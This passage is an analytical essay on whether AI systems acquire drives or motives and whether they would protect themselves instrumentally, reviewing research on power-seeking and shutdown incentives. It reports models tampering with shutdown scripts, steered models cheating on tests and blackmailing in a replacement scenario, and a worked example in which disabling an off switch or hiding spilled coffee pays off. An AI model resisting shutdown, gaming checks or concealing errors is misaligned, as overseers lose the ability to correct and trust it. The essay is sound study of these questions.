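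The bodies spent about 3% of their time near the food at first, and 68%, 74% and 86% after selection in the three runs. A constant push in one direction could achieve at most about 41%, so the controllers were using their senses. Shkolnikov then swapped left and right in the food signal. Controllers that could no longer mutate steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it, while populations that kept mutating recovered to above 41% in all three runs.

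In an easier version of the dish, a rough guidance signal already brought the body close to the food, and selection settled on a steady backward push that kept the body from turning. This worked better than the guidance alone but worse than real steering, and it wasn't what Shkolnikov had expected to evolve. The result is a small example of how hard it is to specify a drive indirectly, through the conditions under which behaviour persists.

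These results don't demonstrate hunger in the sense used here, because the controllers never detect how much of their lifetime is left. One that is about to expire reacts to the food signal just as a new one would. Shkolnikov uses "drive" more broadly, for any influence that determines whether behaviour continues, stops or changes. He also says that the experiment doesn't show self-preservation by an individual controller. The food-seeking wasn't inherited from animals, since selection inside the dish produced it.

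### Does something have to be at stake?

A common objection to all these designs is that a variable in a computer isn't a need. A programmer can store the number 4, call it energy, and reward the machine for raising it to 10, but nothing bad happens to the machine if the number stays at 4.

The equations for hunger give this objection some support, because they contain no term for ceasing to exist. Suppose switching the robot off ends its rewards, so its future score is zero. If hunger is measured as plain distance from the set point of 10, a robot at level 4 that is about to eat has 3 points to lose, but a robot already at 10 has nothing to lose because it can't get any closer. If its energy is going to fall before its next meal, it would even score slightly better switched off. An engineer can therefore build a fairly realistic hunger without a wish to go on existing. To add that wish,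 the engineer would have to include a separate penalty for shutdown, which critics could again dismiss as a number.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the missing element is self-production, or autopoiesis. A living thing constantly makes and replaces its own parts, from proteins to whole tissues. To do so it must take in resources and get rid of waste, and it dies if the process stops for long. Some conditions are therefore good for it and others bad, even if it has no nervous system to detect the difference, and Heylighen sees this as the origin of value. Even a single cell, for example, has a membrane that lets in food and keeps out poison.

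Natural selection then added what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, mechanisms inside an animal that reject a bad action before it kills the animal. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry, which might be poisonous. Later selectors work further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while seeing a thorn bush lets it avoid the pain. Any selector can fail, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet, but animals that made such mistakes systematically left fewer descendants. Over time, animals evolved many partly overlapping checks, including hormones, the senses and the immune system.

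According to Heylighen, AI systems lack this arrangement. They produce answers for people rather than producing themselves. A data centre needs electricity and cooling, but engineers designed the computation to ignore both, so a model does nothing when its power is about to fail. He concludes that such systems have only "acquired preferences", have no motive of their own to survive or dominate, and can't suffer.

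Marshall makes a similar argument with a narrower conclusion in an article in The Conversation, according to Digi24's account. He applies his contrast between a rabbit's constant self-repair and an AI system's reliance on outside equipment to the shutdown tests. The models that interfered moved or renamed the script, changed its permissions or replaced it with something harmless, but none of this created any new activity that kept the model going. Marshall also argues that being switched off is not the same as dying, since death is the irreversible end of the activity that sustains an organism.

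Marshall adds that even if AI systems did undergo something like natural selection, we couldn't conclude from this alone what continuing to run means for any one of them. He claims only that the tests don't demonstrate a desire to survive. Heylighen argues from what AI systems are made of to what they will not want, and that inference is harder to defend.

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have proposed deliberately giving machines a stake in their own survival. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they observe that engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they plan to build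 a robot that can sense threats to its existence and would then have to develop feelings to guide it to safety.

Soft robots suit this plan because flexible bodies can stretch, puncture and tear. Damage to such a body comes in degrees, like an injury, and sensors spread through the material can detect it early. Heylighen objects that ordinary robots, apart from their sensors, consist of hard, inert material and need only electricity. A soft robot would partly meet this objection because it would be vulnerable. But it still wouldn't make its own parts, so on his view it probably wouldn't have values of its own.

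Man and Damasio's proposal also shows why the dispute matters for safety. They recommend building in the goal that Zador and LeCun said AI systems would lack, and they do so because they expect it to make machines more capable.

### Behaviour and feeling

A functionalist would reply that hunger is whatever plays the role of hunger. If a low battery reading makes a robot look for power, give up other activities, work harder as the reading falls and stop when the battery is full, then the robot is hungry, even though it never replaces its own parts. Vicarious selectors seem to support this reply. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry even when the berry is harmless, so the mechanism works without an actual threat to life. An engineer could install such a mechanism without its evolutionary history.

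Heylighen might answer that the animal's taste still belongs to a body that can die, and the robot's doesn't. That difference may be important for whether the system feels anything and irrelevant to whether it behaves as the drive predicts, but people in this debate often treat the two questions as one.

Researchers disagree widely about what a machine would need to feel. Heylighen holds that feeling requires a self-producing body that events can help or harm, and that worries about chatbots suffering can be set aside for now. But he doesn't claim that only biological organisms could ever have experiences, and he thinks computers may be able to simulate the evolution of self-producing networks. Man and Damasio propose a vulnerable body that monitors itself as the basis for feeling. Byrnes expects an AI that works like a brain to be conscious whatever motives its builders give it, even if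 they try to prevent consciousness. Behavioural tests won't settle the disagreement, because the same behaviour can be interpreted differently under each theory.

Researchers could test the second question by experiment. They could offer a robot the same charger at several battery levels, give it a competing urgent need, and present a signal that predicts a power cut. If it has a drive like an animal's, it should work hardest for power when the battery is lowest, work less hard when something else is urgent, and charge early when it detects the signal. They could also make its sensor wrongly show an empty battery. The robot will go to the charger just as it would if the battery were empty, so the behaviour depends on the reading and not on any real danger.

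This is a serious problem for Heylighen's argument if it is meant to reassure us about how AI systems will behave. Even if they have nothing at stake, as he claims, designers can still build one that acts to protect itself, and LeCun's proposed module for detecting damage to the agent would encourage it to do so. Heylighen says that a model's energy supply plays no part in its decisions, but engineers designed such systems that way and could change that. He also says that nothing is left of an upsetting conversation once someone deletes the chat history, which fits a simple chatbot better than an agent with lasting memory. Shkolnikov points out that an agent can accumulate memories and alter its surroundings even if its underlying model never changes.

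The biology suggests that designed drives are likely to leave more gaps in self-protection than evolved ones, because an engineer's list of variables covers only the dangers the engineer thought of. A robot that monitors only its battery will roll through a puddle to reach its charger, even if the water ruins its circuits. A rabbit has defences against cold, infection, thirst, blood loss and bad food because its ancestors faced them all. A machine might avoid such gaps if its builders were very thorough, or if it were intelligent enough to work out for itself what could stop it.

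A machine doesn't get all its preferences from its designers' lists, either. Heylighen himself accepts that language models absorb human values from the text they learn to predict, although no engineer chose those values one by one.

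## Learning human motives from human text

A language model can pick up a motive that no engineer built in. People wrote most of its training text, and what they write about depends on what they want. They write love letters, obituaries, war memoirs and complaints about neighbours because they have attachments, fears and rivalries, and many of these motives have an evolutionary history. A species that evolved to live mostly alone, as orangutans do, would presumably write less about loyalty.

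To predict human text well, a network has to learn something about the motives behind it. Suppose two brothers in a story learn that their father has left the farm to the younger one. The older brother congratulates him and goes out to the barn alone. Almost any continuation would be grammatical, but a network that has learned how envy usually works will give a slammed door a higher probability than cheerful whistling. Whenever the real story continues that way, gradient descent strengthens whatever led to the better prediction, without anyone having to label the passage "envy".

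At this stage engineers call the network a base model, and it will continue either brother's speech equally readily. Post-training then makes one character the default, usually a helpful assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad conduct that a base model draws on when asked to play a given character. Post-training changes that range, but it starts from what the model has already learned from text about how such a character behaves.

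Learning from human text is less direct than copying a brain, because the model learns from descriptions of motives such as envy rather than from the circuits that produce them. A model that ends up with such a motive has still inherited it, but this is hard to establish because a model can use its knowledge of a motive without having the motive.

### Representing, portraying and acting on a motive

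A model represents a motive if it holds information about the motive that improves its predictions. It portrays the motive when it writes as someone who has that motive. It acts on the motive if the motive affects what it does in its usual role, when nobody has asked it to play a character.

An assistant that can explain why Othello turns on Desdemona represents jealousy, and if a user asks it for a new speech in Othello's voice, it portrays jealousy. If the assistant were working on a company's accounts alongside another AI system and started hiding that system's good work from their manager, though nothing in its instructions suggested this, it would be acting on something like jealousy. Only the last case would involve a motivation, in the sense of a lasting tendency to seek or avoid something.

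Portraying a motive is harder to separate from acting on it once a model's words have effects. The Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares chatbots to improvisers who go along with any scene. But Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed for it, warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only playing a role. Distinguishing a role from a lasting motive still helps to predict when harm will occur, since a lasting motive would carry over to the next task, whereas a role should end when the scene changes.

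Heylighen thinks the values that models learn from text remain symbolic descriptions that appear in response to prompts, with no bodily drive to sustain them. He also doesn't expect AI training to produce a desire for power. But historians and novelists often write about the wars, coups and poisonings that he gives as examples of what the human instinct for dominance has led to. If models absorb human values from text, it isn't clear why they would absorb kindness but not rivalry.

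### "We are" and "they are"

People readily favour their own group. In classic experiments they did so even when the groups differed only in whether members preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested for the same pattern in 77 language models, ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to models from early 2024.

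The researchers had each model write 2,000 sentences, half beginning "We are" and half "They are", and used a separate program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could continue from just those two words, all but four were more positive about "we", and all but six were more negative about "they". On average, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher for "they". If 40% of the "they" sentences were positive, for example, 93% higher odds would mean that about 56% of the "we" sentences were positive.

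Human writing on the web showed the same bias, with figures of 68% and 70%. In favouritism towards "we", 44 of the 56 models did not differ significantly from the human average.

This is good evidence that the models represent the bias and can portray it, but weak evidence about whether they act on it. One model began a sentence with "We are a group of talented young people", but it doesn't belong to any such group. Much web text beginning "We are" comes from businesses and clubs describing themselves, so a model that predicts such text well should continue it positively, whatever its own attitude to groups.

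Hu and colleagues also gave models from three families further training on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher for "we" than for "they". Afterward, they were 361% higher. The odds of a negative sentence were higher for "they" than for "we", and this difference rose from 83% to 550%. When the researchers first removed the posts' positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them", the smallest GPT-2 model ended up about as biased as before the extra training, or less so. This shows that the text causes the bias, although the researchers measured bias only in how the models complete sentences.

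The bias also appears in ordinary use. An earlier version of the work, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), analysed real conversations with chatbots. In one collection, ChatGPT's "we" sentences had 71% higher odds of being positive than its "they" sentences, which had 40% higher odds of being negative. The users' sentences were more biased on both measures. Some of ChatGPT's sentences were presumably drafts of letters and advertisements for those users, which would again be portrayal.

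Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in Mandarin with ten Chinese models. The published version, *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026), reports a similar gap between "we" and "they". Training the models to follow instructions often narrowed the gap in positive and negative tone, but the gap in toxic language was more persistent. In several models, the feminine written form of "they" drew more toxic sentences than the default form. So the pattern isn't limited to English, and post-training seems to weaken it without removing it.

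### A human-looking bias that text doesn't explain

A model can resemble people for other reasons. Most people judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models show this bias more strongly than people do.

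In one study, 285 Americans and four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation. In the moral dilemmas, which included assisted suicide and whistleblowing, the models favoured doing nothing more often than people did. They were also more willing than people to make sacrifices for the common good. A second experiment reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most of the models leaned towards "no" with either wording, so they could reverse their advice on the same dilemma, whereas people showed no such bias.

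The models' omission bias seems to have come from chatbot training, rather than from exaggerating a bias learned from human writing. When the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1, only the one that Meta had trained as a chatbot was biased. The base model didn't show either bias, and neither did Centaur, a version with further training on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, quotes Maier's explanation that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour in a chatbot.

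Omission bias could still have a human source, because people who rate answers may object more to harmful advice than to harmful silence and pass that bias on through their ratings. That wouldn't explain the models' preference for "no", which the human participants lacked. Perhaps training a chatbot to be cautious produces both biases. Either way, only the comparison with the base model revealed that the bias came from a later stage of training, though it looked inherited from text.

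The results of tests like these also depend on how the questions are presented. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about their moral judgements could not be upheld. Models' reports about themselves are no more reliable. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave dilemmas to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in the same words that human participants had seen. Sometimes a model replied that as an AI it had no personal feelings or moral preferences, then chose an option when the researchers insisted. Post-training probably shaped both the denial and the choice.

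### Giving up points to avoid pain

Animals will put up with discomfort, such as extreme temperatures, to get something they want, such as tastier food. Biologists treat this as evidence, though not proof, that an animal feels pleasure and pain, because feelings could provide a common scale for comparing very different things. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to test nine large language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*

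Each model was told to get as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and would receive that many points. In a control test, all nine models chose 3 in all 50 attempts. The researchers then told the models that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain, with a stated intensity from 1 to 10, and ran the game 50 times at each intensity.

Six of the nine models became less likely to choose 3 as the pain rating rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the points when the pain was mild and mostly gave them up once it passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 tended to avoid even slight pain. When choosing 2 promised pleasure, GPT-4o gave up the extra point if the pleasure was strong enough, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose the points.

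No model received any pain or had a body in which to feel it, and Keeling and colleagues say the experiment isn't a test of sentience. They interpret the results as support for the idea that some models represent, in fair detail, how strongly pain and pleasure motivate. But the models also used that representation to make a choice against the goal the researchers had given them, without being told to play a suffering character, so the result goes a little beyond representation towards acting on a motive.

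This is only limited evidence of an inherited motive, because the prompt itself brought up the pain, and some responses seem to depend on its wording. When the prompt described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ avoided the more intense kinds but went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of games with "extremely intense" pain, but in only 8% with "excruciating" pain. It would be strange for an animal to find a severe shock unacceptable and a worse one tolerable. A model that has learned how people use these words could easily do this, for instance if "excruciating" often appears in jokes and complaints about trivial things.

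### Turning an emotion up inside a model

If a model's representation of an emotion affects its behavior, changing the representation should change the behavior. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, tested this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They recorded the activity inside the network and identified a pattern characteristic of each emotion. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked on other tasks.

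In one test, the model had to write a program that would pass a set of checks, but no honest solution could pass them all. The model became more likely to cheat, by writing code that passed the checks without solving the problem, when the pattern for desperation was strengthened, and less likely when the pattern for calm was. The two patterns had similar effects on blackmail in a scenario where the model faced replacement.

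Sometimes the model cheated more while its written reasoning stayed calm, so the cheating was not just part of playing a desperate character. A pattern that the researchers had found through stories about other people's feelings was affecting the model's decisions in an unrelated task.

This is probably the best evidence that something learned from text about human feelings can affect a model's behavior. But the researchers strengthened the patterns artificially, so the experiment doesn't show how often desperation affects the model in ordinary use. The patterns seem to come largely from text prediction, with post-training changing how readily they become active. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage, and don't persist the way a rabbit's fear does after the fox has gone. They are more like a reader's grasp of each scene, although they can affect what the model does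 next.

### Changing what a model reads

Researchers can't rerun human evolution to see whether machines would turn out differently, but they can train two otherwise identical models on different text. If the models then behave differently, the text caused the difference. A resemblance between model and human behavior can't establish this by itself, as the results on omission bias show.

Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable values, on at least 550 billion tokens (words and parts of words). One model learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from text that had been filtered to remove most material about AI, about 9% of the documents in the main training stage. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news reports, research papers and film summaries, in which AI systems faced high-stakes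 decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and offered it two actions. In one situation, the assistant is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, those that went against what the developers wanted. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article questions but not like those in the textbook questions.

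| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The largest effect came from adding documents about well-behaved AI, and it extended to questions the documents didn't cover. It also survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of training before post-training.

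The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. The researchers offered two options and tested both orders, so a model that always picked the first would choose misconduct 50% of the time. The model with badly behaved AI in its training text chose it 51% of the time, which is close to guessing and shows no real preference for misconduct. After post-training, this model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove.

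The models were small, and the questions tested choices they could state in a sentence or two, not their behavior over a long task. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the researchers didn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

A more basic limit is that the researchers changed what the models read about AI but left in human writing such as love letters and war memoirs. The experiment shows that text can shape a model's conduct, but not that human loyalty or fear carries over from text into conduct. Fiction about AI could still be an indirect route, because authors tend to give their machines human motives. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 says that it is afraid as an astronaut disconnects it. Writers from a species that did not fear death might have written that scene differently.

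A direct test would train matched models, some of them on text from which most expressions of a human motive, such as group loyalty, had been removed. Researchers would then check whether each resulting assistant favoured its own team in work where nobody had mentioned sides. The Twitter experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closest, but it changed only a late stage of training and measured the sentences models wrote rather than the decisions they made.

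### Why hunger is harder to learn than loyalty

Text describes some motives that a language model could act on and others that it couldn't. People have written a lot about hunger, and a chatbot can describe it very well. But hunger is a drive, so it has to vary with the state of whoever has it, and a language model has no blood sugar to fall and nothing to eat. If a prompt says that the speaker hasn't eaten for two days, the model can change its answers to suit, but it is responding to the prompt rather than to a need of its own. The same is true of sexual desire.

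Fatigue is a slightly more complicated case. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist quoted in the Quanta Magazine essay, imagines a robot whose skills weaken when it doesn't use them and which may overheat when it does. Such a robot might ask to put off a job until tomorrow. A language model could make the same request because its training text contains many like it, but a day's rest wouldn't help it. Its closest equivalent to tiredness may be becoming less reliable in very long conversations, and human writing about exhaustion isn't much of a guide to that.

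Loyalty, status and revenge need much less. An agent can act on these motives if it has other agents around and some record of who did what. An assistant that works in a company's shared files with several people and other AI systems has both. If text passes on any human motives in a form that affects conduct, these social ones seem the most likely, and people also write about them most openly.

If Turner is right that people come to fear death by working out what it would take from them, a model could learn that reasoning from text without having the older aversions to pain and suffocation. It would still have to work out what counts as its own death. This could be the end of a conversation, the deletion of its files or its replacement by a newer version, but none of these closely matches what happens to a person. For example, a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, so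 ending one conversation doesn't affect the others. A model that applied the human fear of death to itself without considering these differences could fear something that does it no harm.

Anthropic addresses this mistake in its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing the character it wants the model to have. The company asks Claude to explore what memory and continuity would mean for an entity like itself, without assuming that its case must mirror that of a human in its situation. This is Anthropic's aim and isn't evidence of what Claude does. But the company uses the constitution in training, so the passage is an attempt to weaken a possible carry-over of human motives by giving the model different text to learn from. The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that this could have some effect, although the models they tested were much smaller and answered questions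 with two options.

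## Survival as a means to other goals

A machine with a job to do could also protect itself without any fear of death, whether copied, designed or learned from text, because it can't do the job once it stops running.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made this argument with a robot built only to play chess. He claimed that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources whatever the risk to other people. He called these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless something counteracts them. In the sense used here they are instrumental goals because, unlike hunger, they don't have to vary with the robot's internal state. Omohundro (2016) writes that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands the logic, although adults at his lectures have stood up, red in the face, to object.

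In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea into a thesis called instrumental convergence. It holds that a few intermediate goals would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that even a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

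Yudkowsky and Soares use the same example, with a truck as the threat, to argue that an AI doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid being destroyed. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that any danger to people comes from what the AI does to protect itself, whatever its reason.

Hinton makes a similar argument. Asked for the Quanta Magazine essay whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Even if nobody tells it to survive, "it will derive this goal". His argument doesn't require an instinct, but it implies that every such agent will want to survive. A simple calculation shows that this claim is too strong.

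### A coffee a day

Suppose a robot delivers one coffee a day, and its only goal is to deliver as many as it can. On each trip there is a 10% chance that a truck will destroy it before it arrives, and nobody will replace it. It can make itself completely safe by giving up half of one delivery.

Without protection, the robot has a 0.9 chance of delivering the first coffee, a 0.9 × 0.9 chance of delivering the second, and so on. Over n days it can expect to deliver:

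0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ = 9 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

With protection, it can expect n − 0.5.

| Length of the job | Coffees without protection | Coffees with protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 days | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 days | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 days | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| 30 days | 8.6 | 29.5 |

The robot should protect itself if the job lasts three days or more, but not if it is shorter. The decision also depends on how many coffees the robot must give up to protect itself. Protection is worth giving up as many as about 4.1 coffees on a ten-day job, but only a tenth of a coffee on a one-day job. So an intelligent agent could reason correctly and still decide not to protect itself.

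The same calculation applies to an off switch. Suppose there is a 10% chance each day that the owner will switch the robot off for good before it delivers the coffee, and that disabling the switch would reduce its deliveries by half a coffee. The numbers are the same as for the truck, so on a ten-day job the robot would do best by disabling the switch. This is why the argument worries AI safety researchers. Russell made the same point in an online debate in 2019, with a simple model in which the robot's best plan is to disable the human who might switch it off.

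### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The coffee robot has one goal, and its owner chose it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studied how common such incentives are across different goals. It used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a fixed list of states, a list of actions, and known probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each state brings a reward, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

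Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of four states: switched off, or running in the kitchen, the hall or the garden. Its goal is to maximize its average reward over an unlimited future, so the rewards it receives before settling make no difference. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the best policy is to stay on.

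Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, plus some extra ones, most ways of reassigning the rewards favour the first action. Being switched off usually leads to a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on leaves many possibilities open. In Pac-Man, for example, a ghost can end the game at once, but a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

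Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. By this definition, staying on counts as seeking power, because an agent that is off can't do anything. Their theorems don't establish that an agent that seeks power in this sense would try to dominate anyone, and they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower others.

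The results also depend on several assumptions:

- The world has a limited number of states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in.
- The agent acts perfectly, which real trained systems rarely do.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future.
- "Most" means most reassignments of the rewards, with each counted once.

The last assumption makes the theorems hard to apply to real systems, because developers don't choose goals at random. They could aim for one of the six cases in which being off is best. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't give the AI an incentive to stay on. We therefore can't use the theorems to estimate how likely a particular AI is to resist being switched off.

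Later work relaxes the second assumption. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from perfect policies to learned ones. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued in 2023 that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark points out in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that this is also a mathematical argument, not an experiment.

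### Do most goals really favour survival?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also asks what an agent with random goals would do, and finds much less support for Bostrom. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds to her making choices that promote her survival. The same goes for increasing her intelligence or acquiring resources. But he finds that she would tend to leave less to chance, preserve her existing desires, and prefer choices that give her more options later.

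The last of these tendencies would often be a reason to stay alive, because if staying alive leaves more plans available, one of them is more likely to be the best. But Gallow says that these plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he doesn't know which effect would be stronger in a particular decision. He thinks the best way to challenge his argument is to question how he assigns probabilities to different desires. How he assigns them is also one reason his results differ from Turner's. In Turner's model, the agent gets rewards for the states it visits, whereas Sia may have desires about anything, including how her own life ends.

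Gallow also argues, without relying on random desires, that something can be valuable to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Likewise, safety would help the coffee robot on a one-day job, but pursuing it wouldn't be worth the effort. If Sia's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, making herself more intelligent first would just delay the delivery.

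Clark replies that we don't need to consider random goals. If an agent has a goal that requires it to keep running for some time, then shutting it down early makes success less likely, by definition. This argument seems right, and it fits real systems better because people give them tasks that take time. But Clark concedes that it shows only that the agent has an incentive to avoid early shutdown. Without knowing how large the incentive is, we can't predict that the agent will act on it.

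In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that we often can't say which of an agent's options would give it more power unless we know what it wants. He finds the claim more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If so, it is less predictive for today's assistants, which mostly choose between ordinary ways of doing a task.

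A separate dispute concerns whether agents would protect their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. A reply on LessWrong suggests that AIs may preserve their goals anyway, if they judge the future by the values they have now. One reason it gives for expecting people to build such AIs is that humans judge the future in roughly this way. If developers or training data passed on this human tendency, self-protection in AIs might be partly inherited after all.

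### Could a real agent plan this far ahead?

Heylighen thinks the whole picture is unrealistic, because an agent that judged every step by a single final goal would have too many possibilities to consider. This is a version of the frame problem in AI, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without examining everything. A chess player has about 30 moves to choose from on each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent in the real world would face far more possibilities than a chess player does.

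Heylighen thinks removing obstacles would be a hopeless goal for such an agent. Someone who wanted to protect a paperclip factory from everything would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds, computer viruses and countless other dangers. Replacing wood with metal would stop the termites, but the metal could rust. Heylighen argues that a truly intelligent agent avoids this problem by having many rough values, which help it pick out what matters and which limit one another.

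Heylighen's chess example doesn't support his conclusion very well, because computers beat the best human players while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. Similarly, an agent could notice that someone is about to switch it off, and that this is relevant to its task, without listing every possible obstacle. It could also follow a rough rule, such as staying in working order, without recalculating the benefits each time. Heylighen's account of animals relies on shortcuts like this, since an animal spits out a bitter berry without considering every way it might die.

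The frame problem is a good reason to doubt that an AI could eliminate every conceivable threat, and it counts against the assumption that agents act perfectly, but it doesn't rule out ordinary self-protection. Heylighen could answer that a language model chooses steps that seem plausible given human writing, and that harming people to finish a task usually won't seem plausible. That may be true of a model that has only learned to predict text. But if developers also reward it for completing long tasks, training could strengthen whatever habits help it finish them.

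Melanie Mitchell objects that people don't work this way either. Someone asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't try to gather all the world's resources so that nothing can stop them. This is a fair objection to the more extreme versions of the argument. But the person probably does look before crossing the road, and fetching one cup is too short a job to justify elaborate precautions.

Ezequiel Di Paolo makes the more fundamental objection that a system would have to care about its own existence before it could really care about anything else, so survival could never be a mere subgoal. He may be right about what caring requires, but a robot can avoid a truck without caring in this sense.

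### Can engineers keep the goal limited?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the convergence thesis treats an AI's goals too much like an animal's. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, he points out that no chess program about to win resists being switched off, even though it can't deliver checkmate once unplugged. Its goal covers only the present game, or even the present move.

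The chess robot in Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), by contrast, aims to win as many games as possible against good players, which gives it a reason to care about games it hasn't started yet. It can also act outside the game, whereas an ordinary chess program can only choose moves. Each man could therefore be right about the machine he describes.

Boudry recommends that engineers give AI systems goals that are conditional and limited in time, such as doing a task only while they are running and always subject to further instructions. This would work for the coffee robot. If it cared only about today's coffee, it would turn down protection every morning, because protection isn't worth it for a one-day job. But over ten days it would deliver only 5.9 coffees on average, instead of 9.5. Its owner could pay for the protection instead, if they knew about the danger.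 Otherwise, they would have a reason to prefer a robot that plans further ahead, and companies that want AI agents to manage long projects may well prefer the same.

He also suggests an explicit rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the agent's reward to zero. Clark's argument shows a possible gap in this rule, because an agent can make people less likely to switch it off without resisting when they try. The coffee robot might never touch its off switch but stop mentioning the coffee it spills, so that its owner has no reason to switch it off. The rule would have to cover this too, and engineers can't write such a rule into a trained network and be sure that the network has learned it. The agent that ran past the coin, for example, had learned a different goal from the one its designers intended.

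Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, starts from a view similar to Boudry's, that AI systems are artefacts whose ends come from outside. But he treats their instrumental goals as features that people will have to manage, not as faults they can eliminate.

Other designs change the agent's reasons instead of forbidding particular actions. The coffee robot is certain that its owner wants coffee. If it were unsure, it could treat her attempt to switch it off as evidence that she doesn't, perhaps because she has given up caffeine. It would then have a reason to let her do so. Clark accepts that his argument doesn't apply to agents that are uncertain about their goals, as long as their estimates are accurate and the human acts rationally. It also doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, which for some pairs of outcomes neither prefer one nor regard the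 two as equally good. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents with such preferences so that they won't resist shutdown.

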